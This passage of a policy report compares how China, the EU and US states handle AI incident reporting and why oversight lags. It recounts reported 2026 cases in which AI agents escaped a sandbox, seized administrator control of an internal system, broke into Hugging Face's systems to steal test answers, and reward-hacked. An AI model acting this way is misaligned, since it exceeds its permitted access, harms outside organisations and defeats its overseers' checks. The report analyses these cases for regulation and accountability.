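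That arrangement works only if companies cannot easily launch without permission. App stores help to prevent such launches, because the deep-synthesis provisions require them to check an app's filing and security assessment and to reject or remove apps that break the rules. 解 and 赵 report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures applied, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the necessary permits. The fines for failing to file an algorithm are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), and apply only if a company refuses to correct the fault or the case is serious. The authorities can also order a company to suspend a generative AI service, which would cost a large provider far more.

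Specialists disagree about whether the filing system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Bit Wise, writes that many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local offices. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan's view for companies launching their own chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the growing number of products that only need registration.

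The regulator's head start creates a difficulty for companies, which cannot plan around a review with no published time limit as they could around a fixed date in a statute. Bit Wise suggests that some may concentrate on business customers, or launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home.

### What the filings tell the regulator

The public entries contain little. Sheehan and Du found that the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a formula that an outsider could almost have guessed. It adds up searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a measure of interaction. They learned from the registry's user manual that companies send the government much more. The confidential part of the filing names each training dataset and its source, states whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and includes the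 security self-assessment. It does not appear to include the underlying code.

Most of this information serves to control what the public sees. The Carnegie Endowment's 2023 study identifies information control as a central goal of all three rules, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be officials' main concern when they test a model. The filings are useful for more than censorship, though, because the 31 risk categories include discrimination and psychological harm as well as violations of "core socialist values". Under TC260-003, companies should also pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But the document sets no number of test questions or pass rate for those dangers, so a company can meet every numerical threshold without testing for them.

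The filing system applies to services rather than models. Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* notes that the first list covered 24 companies and included only consumer services. The interim measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research without filing. Officials have interpreted "public" fairly broadly, and some products for business customers may have needed a filing.

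Within that scope, the authorities have stronger powers than the AI Office had in its first year. From the day the interim measures applied, they could enforce them by inspecting services and requiring providers to explain the source and scale of their training data, how staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Providers must also give the authorities technical support.

The duty to report after launch is narrower. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The interim measures set no deadline in days for either report. They do not mention a model that deceives its developer, escapes a test environment or attacks another organisation's computers without a user's instruction.

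Some of those events could fall under general cybersecurity law. Since 1 November 2025, the CAC's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents have required most network operators to report larger incidents to the provincial CAC within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report within one hour. Both deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days. But the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report a break-in, possibly without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. The company that built the agent might know far more and have no equivalent duty. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but doesn't require AI developers to report incidents.

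Other changes in 2026 widened the range of public products under supervision. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes new measures on AI that imitates human interaction, such as companion chatbots. These took effect in July, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), and the CAC's list for September and October includes one such service and three others that run on phones. Merits & Tree also reports that in the first phase of a CAC campaign against misuse of AI, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information. The number of products was more than ten times the number of services that had completed a filing by then, so approval before launch evidently leaves many problems for officials to find afterwards.

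A general AI law could extend reporting to severe risks and to models used only in-house. China's economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up the drafting of such a law.

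## What reached governments when AI incidents happened in 2026

By July 2026 AI developers had to report incidents to both the EU and California. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. Within three weeks Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, but California said its law did not require a report.

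China's filing system was not tested in this way. It covers services open to the public rather than models under development, and no Chinese developer had revealed a comparable incident by late July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED notes that incidents may have happened without being revealed.

### When OpenAI knew

| Date (2026) | Event |
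|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal system; they decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of that system and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
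| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), dates the start of the intrusion to 9 July because it follows a count that includes the agents' earlier activity on the internet.

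Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but that it did not know which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after the two companies compared evidence. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done.

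The reporting deadline also depends on what counts as "discovery". SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after it disclosed the incident publicly. A law that also covered agents escaping their controls inside the company might have started the 15 days on 27 June, making the report due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

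Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told California legislators on 10 August that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside company running the tests had left internet access on by mistake, and the models had not broken out of anything, according to the hearing transcript from CalMatters. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

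Nobody has published a full record of when each government heard from OpenAI.

| Authority | First known contact about Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Before the public disclosure of 21 July, according to Commission officials; exact date not public |
| Law enforcement and other authorities | Date not public; OpenAI confirmed the contact to Bloomberg in the week of its disclosure |
| US and UK government institutes that test AI | Date not public; by 10 August |
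| Cal OES | Date not public; by 10 August |

### California's definition, category by category

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI think tank apply them to the break-in and find that three require actual harm.

| Category | What the law requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
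|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a catastrophic risk | Far below both figures |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Control arguably lost, but no reported injury |
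| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

Only the deception category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena find each part of it uncertain. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may just have used every means available to finish the task, and in July no public information showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In its technical report, OpenAI now calls the conduct reward hacking, which means earning credit in a way the testers did not intend. That term describes cheating but doesn't settle whether the agents deceived anyone in the legal sense.

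Commentators disagree about SB 53's exception for tests. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, noting that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, because the law exempts only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer. KQED's reading would let a company avoid reporting almost anything that went wrong during a safety test.

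Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. The break-in caused little financial harm and hurt nobody, so it was far from an event that could kill 50 people. But the case that it met the requirement is stronger than they allow. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the harm could be great enough. OpenAI says the capabilities its agents showed "represent a critical shift in the security landscape". A regulator could reasonably have asked for a report on that basis, although a court might not have agreed.

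New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the break-in would raise the same doubts under those laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. That would not help if the developer did not have to report the break-in.

### What the state told legislators

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, speaking for the state, told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, but did not say how many reports the portal had received. He had already told the committees that the state knew of the incidents through public disclosures that were voluntary, not required by law.

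Snow did not say which threshold he meant. The law has one for the computing power used to train a model, another for a large developer's revenue and several for harm. If the model was trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model, legislators would need to change which models the law covers. If the problem was the lack of injuries, they would need to change the definition of an incident. Anthropic's case raises both problems, because Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. She asked whether the computing threshold was still appropriate now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

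The hearing barely covered the deception category. The California State Assembly's background paper mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan also omitted the deception category when she listed the thresholds, and she said the loss-of-control category requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, although a single injury is enough. Cal OES may have considered the deception category before the hearing, but Snow did not explain how the agency had reached its conclusion, and nobody asked him to.

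OpenAI had not reached its own public conclusion. John Lindsay, who leads its work with outside security organisations, told the committees that he could not yet classify the incident legally. He said "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether people could contain it. In this incident, the agents were trying to pass the test, and they had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI stopped them.

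Bauer-Kahan concluded that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably help the state more than the reports SB 53 requires. The documents support her conclusion. California's form collects only a few basic facts, while OpenAI's 38-page technical report includes the warnings the company missed. It also covers several of the points Arnold and Llerena said a proper report should address, such as how the company detected the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

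However, voluntary disclosure has a serious weakness because the company chooses what to include. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, to review what its agents had done and publish their own findings. Their review is a useful check, but California had no power to require it.

### How the definition became so narrow

Late amendments to SB 53 limited some of the categories to events that cause harm. Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told KQED in July 2026 that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. He still considered the law strong. Pho reported that by 9 September Wiener was saying Newsom should have signed the earlier bill,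 SB 1047, instead.

Without the injury requirement, a loss of control alone would have been reportable. OpenAI could still have argued that it had not lost control in the legal sense, but Cal OES would have had much stronger grounds to expect a report.

There is a good argument for keeping the reporting threshold high. AI models misbehave constantly during testing, mostly without consequence. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models. Lindsay said investigators were going through billions of agent actions from the Hugging Face incident. If developers had to report every attempt to get around a restriction, the two new analysts the governor requested for Cal OES could not read all the reports and might miss the serious ones. Companies would also have to take staff off fixing problems to write the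 reports.

The bar could be lowered, though, without requiring companies to report everything. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 logs. In an update to its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described one break-in on the scale of Hugging Face, four accounts on other services that its agents had used during the same incident, and a few more in other tests. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's system would therefore have produced perhaps a dozen reports from the two companies. The number could rise, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent as models improve, but a small office could still read the reports.

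Arnold and Llerena object to the high bar for a different reason. Deciding whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows greater catastrophic risk, often takes an investigation. SB 53 requires a report only if the answer is yes, although reporting is meant to help officials find that answer. They propose asking for a little information about many kinds of event and applying the strict conditions only to more burdensome disclosures. A company could send a brief notice while it contains the problem and give the details later. They also want companies to be able to combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems does not suffer for finding them. This protection matters for voluntary searches, such as Anthropic's search of its logs.

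### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, 32 days after linking its agents to the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had supported the bill only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web, drawing on a Politico report, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed a definition based on conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in easily fits this definition, which requires neither an injury nor proof of deception. Anthropic's three cases would probably fit too, if the law also covered the less capable model.

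OpenAI's definition would be less useful for early warning. On 27 June and 5 July staff found agents misusing OpenAI's own systems, which a definition centred on harm to others might not cover. The word "could" allows a broader reading, since agents that take over one system may be able to attack another. But a company deciding whether to report would have good reason to read the definition narrowly, and it might then cover little more than the incidents companies had already disclosed.

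The request drew mixed reactions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed a leading company acknowledging that a model can be dangerous before release, but found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". The Next Web relayed a Business Insider journalist's more cynical view that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for restraint. The timing matters more than OpenAI's motives. California's legislative session was in its last days, and the governor turned to an executive order four weeks later, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

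### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's definition is broader than California's. Under the AI Act an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

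The Hugging Face break-in did not hurt anyone, and a site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. But the agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, which could amount to serious harm to property, or to a breach of data protection rules if personal information was involved. The duty is clearer under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed and which requires providers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July, and OpenAI seems to have met it comfortably.

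*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. As in California, it is disputed whether the law covers a test that goes wrong.

Two less serious incidents show how uncertain the reporting duty is in practice. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Nor did it file a formal report about RubyGems, an online software library that its agents had targeted in May. Independent researchers disclosed the RubyGems incident on 11 September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

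Euractiv's headline presents the missing RubyGems report as a breach of EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the AI Office knew about the incident, was in contact with OpenAI and had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. OpenAI had reported its worst known incident in July, when the Commission could not yet fine it, and had still not formally reported the other two by mid-September, when the Commission had its new powers.

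Even the report that did arrive left officials with much to find out. The answers to the AI Office's first formal questions about the incidents were due 80 days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Euronews reported that the AI Office had found the documents it received voluntarily insufficient, but it isn't clear whether these included OpenAI's incident report. The July notice was early enough to be useful, but officials evidently needed more detail before they could decide what to do.

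### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 tested a different part of SB 53, the rule that a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards in case such a model acted against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

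OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber capabilities with the ability to work independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. California's Attorney General is the only official who can seek a penalty. The office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

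Within days of the model's release, outsiders compared OpenAI's published framework with what the company had published about the model, so the complaint did not depend on a confidential report. Publication may therefore have given California an earlier warning than its reporting channel could. But the public documents could not show whether OpenAI's interpretation of the framework was the one it had intended when it wrote it. The Attorney General, unlike Cal OES, could seek internal drafts and emails that might settle the question.

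### What arrived by duty and what arrived by choice

| Incident | What reached the EU AI Office | What reached California |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A report, before public disclosure | Public disclosure and voluntary cooperation; the state saw no duty to report |
| Anthropic's three cases | Notice before public disclosure, according to Commission officials | Public disclosure and voluntary cooperation |
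| Meta's incident | Not public | Public disclosure |
| OpenAI and the German-language website | No report from OpenAI | Not public |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | Informal contact; no formal report by 18 September | Not public |

OpenAI's report on Hugging Face is the clearest example of an AI incident reaching a government through a reporting law, though the public record does not show whether the company thought the law required the report or sent it as a precaution. California has no confirmed example of this. The information its officials used at the August hearing came from the companies' own announcements, which were prompted by Hugging Face's decision to disclose the incident publicly.

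California's internal-use risk summaries might have given an earlier warning, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI used only in-house. If OpenAI followed the default schedule, counted from 1 January, a summary was due around 1 July, four days after staff traced the June alert to the agents and ten days before the break-in. It is not public whether OpenAI sent one or whether it mentioned the agents' behaviour.

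Cal OES's portal log would show how many incident reports and summaries had arrived and when. The anonymised annual report due on 1 January 2027 will not fully replace that log. A written explanation of the state's decision on Hugging Face, if one exists, would show which threshold Snow meant and whether anyone had considered the deception category. The date and text of OpenAI's July report would show whether officials in Brussels received enough information to act on or only a notice that something had happened. Only the Attorney General's office can say whether it ever investigated the GPT-5.3-Codex case.

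## Which steps cause the delay, and what would shorten them

California could not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in because its definition of an incident was too narrow. The EU had a broader definition but spent a year without enforcement powers. A measure that speeds up oversight in one regime may therefore do nothing in another. The table compares the same five steps in each regime, counting time from enactment. For China, it uses the interim measures on generative AI.

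| Step | EU AI Act (1 August 2024) | California SB 53 (29 September 2025) | China's interim measures (10 July 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Implementing act in force on 10 August 2026, after 24 months | No further rules necessary | No further rules necessary |
| Guidance | Code of Practice and guidelines in July 2025, after 11½ months | First known briefings for developers by 10 August 2026, after at most 10 months | Test thresholds on 29 February 2024, after 7½ months |
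| Staff | AI Office founded 6 months before; 38 more posts requested for 2027 | Money for two posts from 1 July 2026 at the earliest, after 9 months | Existing CAC offices; number of reviewers not public |
| Intake channel | Opening date not public | Open by 10 August 2026; exact date not public | Filing system open since 2022 |
| Powers | 2 August 2026, after 24 months | Penalties from 1 January 2026, after 3 months; Cal OES cannot demand information | 15 August 2023, after 5 weeks |
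| What held it up | The enforcement date in the Act | Staff and operating procedures | Test thresholds and case-by-case review |

In the EU, legislators could have set an earlier enforcement date, and the AI Office could then have demanded documents sooner. Evaluations and fines would have been harder to bring forward, because officials were still drafting the procedures for them in December 2025.

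In California, by contrast, companies had to report incidents before the state had finished preparing to handle the reports. An urgency clause would have widened that gap by making SB 53 apply on the day Newsom signed it, 94 days sooner. The bill had named Cal OES as the recipient of incident reports only 24 days before the signing, and the agency was still writing its operating procedures more than ten months after it.

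China had powers and a filing system within weeks but no published test. The delay fell mostly on companies, which generally could not launch a service until officials were satisfied with it.

### Duties that need no rulemaking

SB 53 could apply after 94 days because legislators wrote the whole duty into the statute. The US Congress wrote only part of the reporting duty into the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Joe Biden signed on 15 March 2022. CIRCIA will require organisations such as hospitals and power companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24 hours. Congress set those time limits but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which organisations and incidents the law covers. Nobody has to report until CISA's final rule takes effect.

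Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025. The agency missed that deadline, and a shutdown of its parent department disrupted the schedule further (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House only on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House, with deadlines set*, 2026). It was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Mandatory reporting had still not begun by then, almost 56 months after the law was enacted.

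Some of that time was usefully spent fitting the new rule to existing requirements, since many of the organisations already report incidents to other regulators. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said this work had received "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA was also short of staff. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that in September 2026 the agency was about to fill those posts while it finished the rule.

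CIRCIA is an extreme comparison because CISA estimated in its proposal that the law would cover more than 300,000 organisations, too many for a legislature to describe easily in a statute. AI reporting laws cover a few dozen companies at most, and a computing-power threshold identifies most of them well enough to begin.

Skipping rulemaking makes a wrong definition harder to fix. If Congress had passed a bad definition of a cyber incident and given CISA power to revise it, the agency could have fixed it itself. Cal OES has no such power over SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature will have to pass another act to correct the mistake that a late amendment introduced.

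### Existing agencies and early preparation

CISA had existed for more than three years when Biden signed CIRCIA, and it already accepted voluntary reports. Choosing an existing agency therefore does not guarantee speed. It saves the months a government would spend creating an institution and appointing its leaders, but the agency may still lack the necessary rules or staff.

An existing agency also brings its own priorities and budget, and giving it new work makes it easy to underestimate what that work needs. Cal OES asked for $618,000 a year to receive and assess reports from the most advanced developers under SB 53. For a different AI law, AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running a register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, at least eight times as much, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*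 (2025). The tasks differ, and the estimate was for an earlier version of the bill.

A government can also prepare before a law passes. The Commission founded the AI Office six months before the AI Act entered into force, and without that start the office would presumably have been smaller in August 2026. On 1 December 2026, Newsom said he would issue an order the following week so that agencies could start their administrative work for bills that legislators had not yet passed, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

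Officials who prepare before a law is final risk preparing for the wrong one. If they had hired analysts or commissioned software for the July 2025 version of SB 53, they would have done so in the Department of Justice, but legislators later moved the incident reports to Cal OES. Some preparation is still useful, because under almost any reporting law an agency will need a secure mailbox, a few people who understand AI models and a list of whom to call in an emergency.

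CISA has done this kind of work while it waits for CIRCIA's duty to begin. Mascellino reports that it has expanded its existing incident form to collect detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. When the duty begins, CISA will have years of experience with voluntary reports. In California, by contrast, the duty bound companies before the state's agency was prepared.

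### The 90-day order of 2023

The fastest reporting duty for advanced AI in the United States came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

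Biden could move this quickly because he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. On 29 January 2024, the day after the deadline, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Act to compel developers to report. The department later said it had conducted a pilot survey of companies that year. Neither the number of companies that answered nor what officials did with the answers is public. The order therefore shows that a government can impose a reporting duty in three months, but not whether it can obtain usable reports in that time.

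Making the arrangement permanent took much longer. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly notifications on 9 September 2024, 315 days after the order. The department expected at most about 15 companies to meet the thresholds. The rule was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year after the first reporting deadline.

| Milestone | Date | Days after the order |
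|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 30 October 2023 | – |
| Deadline to require reports | 28 January 2024 | 90 |
| Proposal of a permanent rule | 9 September 2024 | 315 |
| Revocation of the order | 20 January 2025 | 448 |

Trump could have repealed a final rule too, but that normally takes a new proposal and public comment, so the reports would have kept coming for months. The Commerce Department's ten-month wait before proposing the rule probably affected how long the system lasted more than the speed of the first 90 days did. Officials who start with an order should begin work on the permanent version at once.

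The method also requires an existing statute that gives the executive power over companies. Newsom had no obvious statute of this kind for AI developers in September 2026, so his order addressed state agencies.

### Rules first, comments later

US agencies can sometimes issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented. The Commerce Department did this on 7 October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Parts of the rule applied the same day and the rest within two weeks, while the comment period ran until the following year.

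The department defined the restricted chips by their computing performance and by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, which fell outside the definition but were still very useful for AI. On 17 October 2023, 375 days after the first rule, the department issued a new one that covered these versions too.

This was an export control rather than a reporting duty, but it shows the tradeoff. The government acted at once, but with a definition that a company could design around. The agency that wrote the definition could then fix it without asking Congress. An AI reporting rule made the same way would have similar weaknesses, though an initial mistake would do less harm because a missed report is easier to remedy than an exported chip.

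California agencies can adopt emergency regulations after only a few days' notice if they show that an emergency exists. These regulations normally expire after 180 days unless the agency renews them or completes the ordinary rulemaking process. But an agency can regulate only where a statute allows it, and SB 53 gives Cal OES too little power to have used this route after the Hugging Face break-in.

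### Approval before launch

Requiring approval before launch, as China does, gives officials information early, but companies don't know how long they will wait, and the regulator is under little pressure to hurry. It also doesn't cover models that never launch, such as the in-house model that OpenAI's agents mainly used in the Hugging Face break-in.

California's November 2026 recommendations propose independent testing and verification during training and development as well as deployment, according to the Governor of California. Checks would start earlier and cover in-house models, but they would require qualified testers, and California has not yet accredited any. If legislators made approval compulsory before there were enough testers, either companies would have to wait for them or the state would have to accept superficial checks.

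### New York and Illinois

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that California's law has become a model for other states. New York adopted a version that takes longer to apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties apply from 1 January 2027, a little over a year later, whereas California's applied 94 days after signing.

New York is using the extra time to set up an office for AI developers, which the RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, creates within the Department of Financial Services. The department regulates banks and insurers and has long experience of examining companies. The office can issue regulations, so New York can add detail to the duties without a new statute. But the office cannot change definitions in the statute, including the definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois both share with California.

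More time before the application date gave New York a better-equipped regulator but did not improve the definition, probably because legislators copied the text before anyone had tested it in a real case. New York could still have amended it after July 2026, but its regular legislative session had ended in June.

The calendar affects lead times differently in Illinois, where the constitution prevents a bill passed after 31 May from taking effect before 1 June of the next year unless three-fifths of each chamber agree. Legislators who want a reporting law to take effect quickly therefore have a reason to pass it by 31 May.

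### How long it takes to repair a law

California has known about the defect in its definition since the summer of 2026. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, and on 10 August Cal OES told legislators that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. An ordinary bill passed before the Legislature's session ended on 31 August would have applied from 1 January 2027. If the bill passes in 2027 instead, it will apply from 1 January 2028, a year later.

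Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, 60 days after OpenAI made the link. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. One was a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. In the order, Newsom also asked about placing independent auditors inside companies' labs, verifying the companies' safety documents and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

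On 23 September, five days after the order, the governor's office announced the experts who would help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Legislators held a hearing with AI company executives in October, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). The state published the recommendations on 18 November, two days after they were due and 121 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

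Those four months probably caused no delay, because no ordinary bill could have moved while the experts worked. The Legislature was not in session after August, and the new one does not convene until 7 December. Only a special session in the autumn would have been faster, and Newsom did not call one.

#### Three routes to a new definition

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January 2027, has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers. SB 53 became a transparency bill in July 2025, and Newsom signed it 82 days later. If a repair bill took 82 days from the day Becerra takes office, he would sign it on 27 March 2027. The date it began to apply would depend on the route.

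| Route | Vote | Application date | Time since 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill with an urgency clause | Two-thirds | 27 March 2027 | 250 days, about 8 months |
| Special session without an urgency clause | Majority | 26 June 2027, if the session also ends on 27 March | 341 days, about 11 months |
| Ordinary bill in the 2027 session | Majority | 1 January 2028 | 530 days, about 17 months |

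An urgency clause would save nine months. Without one, a bill signed in March takes effect the following January, no sooner than a bill signed in September.

Under California's constitution, a law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, or immediately if the bill has an urgency clause. Wolffe reports Newsom's view that such a law would take effect immediately, which is true only with that clause. In 2023, California used a special session to pass a law requiring oil refiners to report more about their prices and profits. Newsom signed it on 28 March and it took effect on 26 June. The law also created an oversight division in the state's energy agency, so a special session can produce both a reporting duty and a regulator in about three months from signature.

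Urgency bills need a larger majority, and the constitution forbids them to create a public office or change an office's duties. Legislators could probably use one to correct a definition, but a bill that gave a new official power to shut down models might need the slower route. If a package contained both changes, splitting it would let the correction go ahead as an urgency bill.

Correcting the definition is one small part of what the Governor of California now proposes. The recommendations also include state safety standards for all AI companies, emergency shutdown orders and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Even supporters disagree about these ideas. AI Special Session's campaign page, *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, calls for an immediate limit on automated AI research and criticizes the report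 for recommending only a standby power. If incident reporting stays in the same bill, a dispute over self-improvement could delay a correction that OpenAI itself has requested.

According to Wolffe, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Wolffe mentions separate proposals from two senators on pacing AI development and on safety standards, so legislators may split the package anyway. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, asked Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers. Wolffe thinks the decision will more likely fall to Becerra, with a new Legislature and a new governor weeks away.

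#### Bringing forward the audit laws

The September order was also meant to speed up two laws that Newsom had signed nine days earlier: SB 813, on accrediting outside verifiers for voluntary audits, and AB 1405, on the register of AI auditors.

| | Signature | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813: criteria for accrediting verifiers | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 | 8 months |
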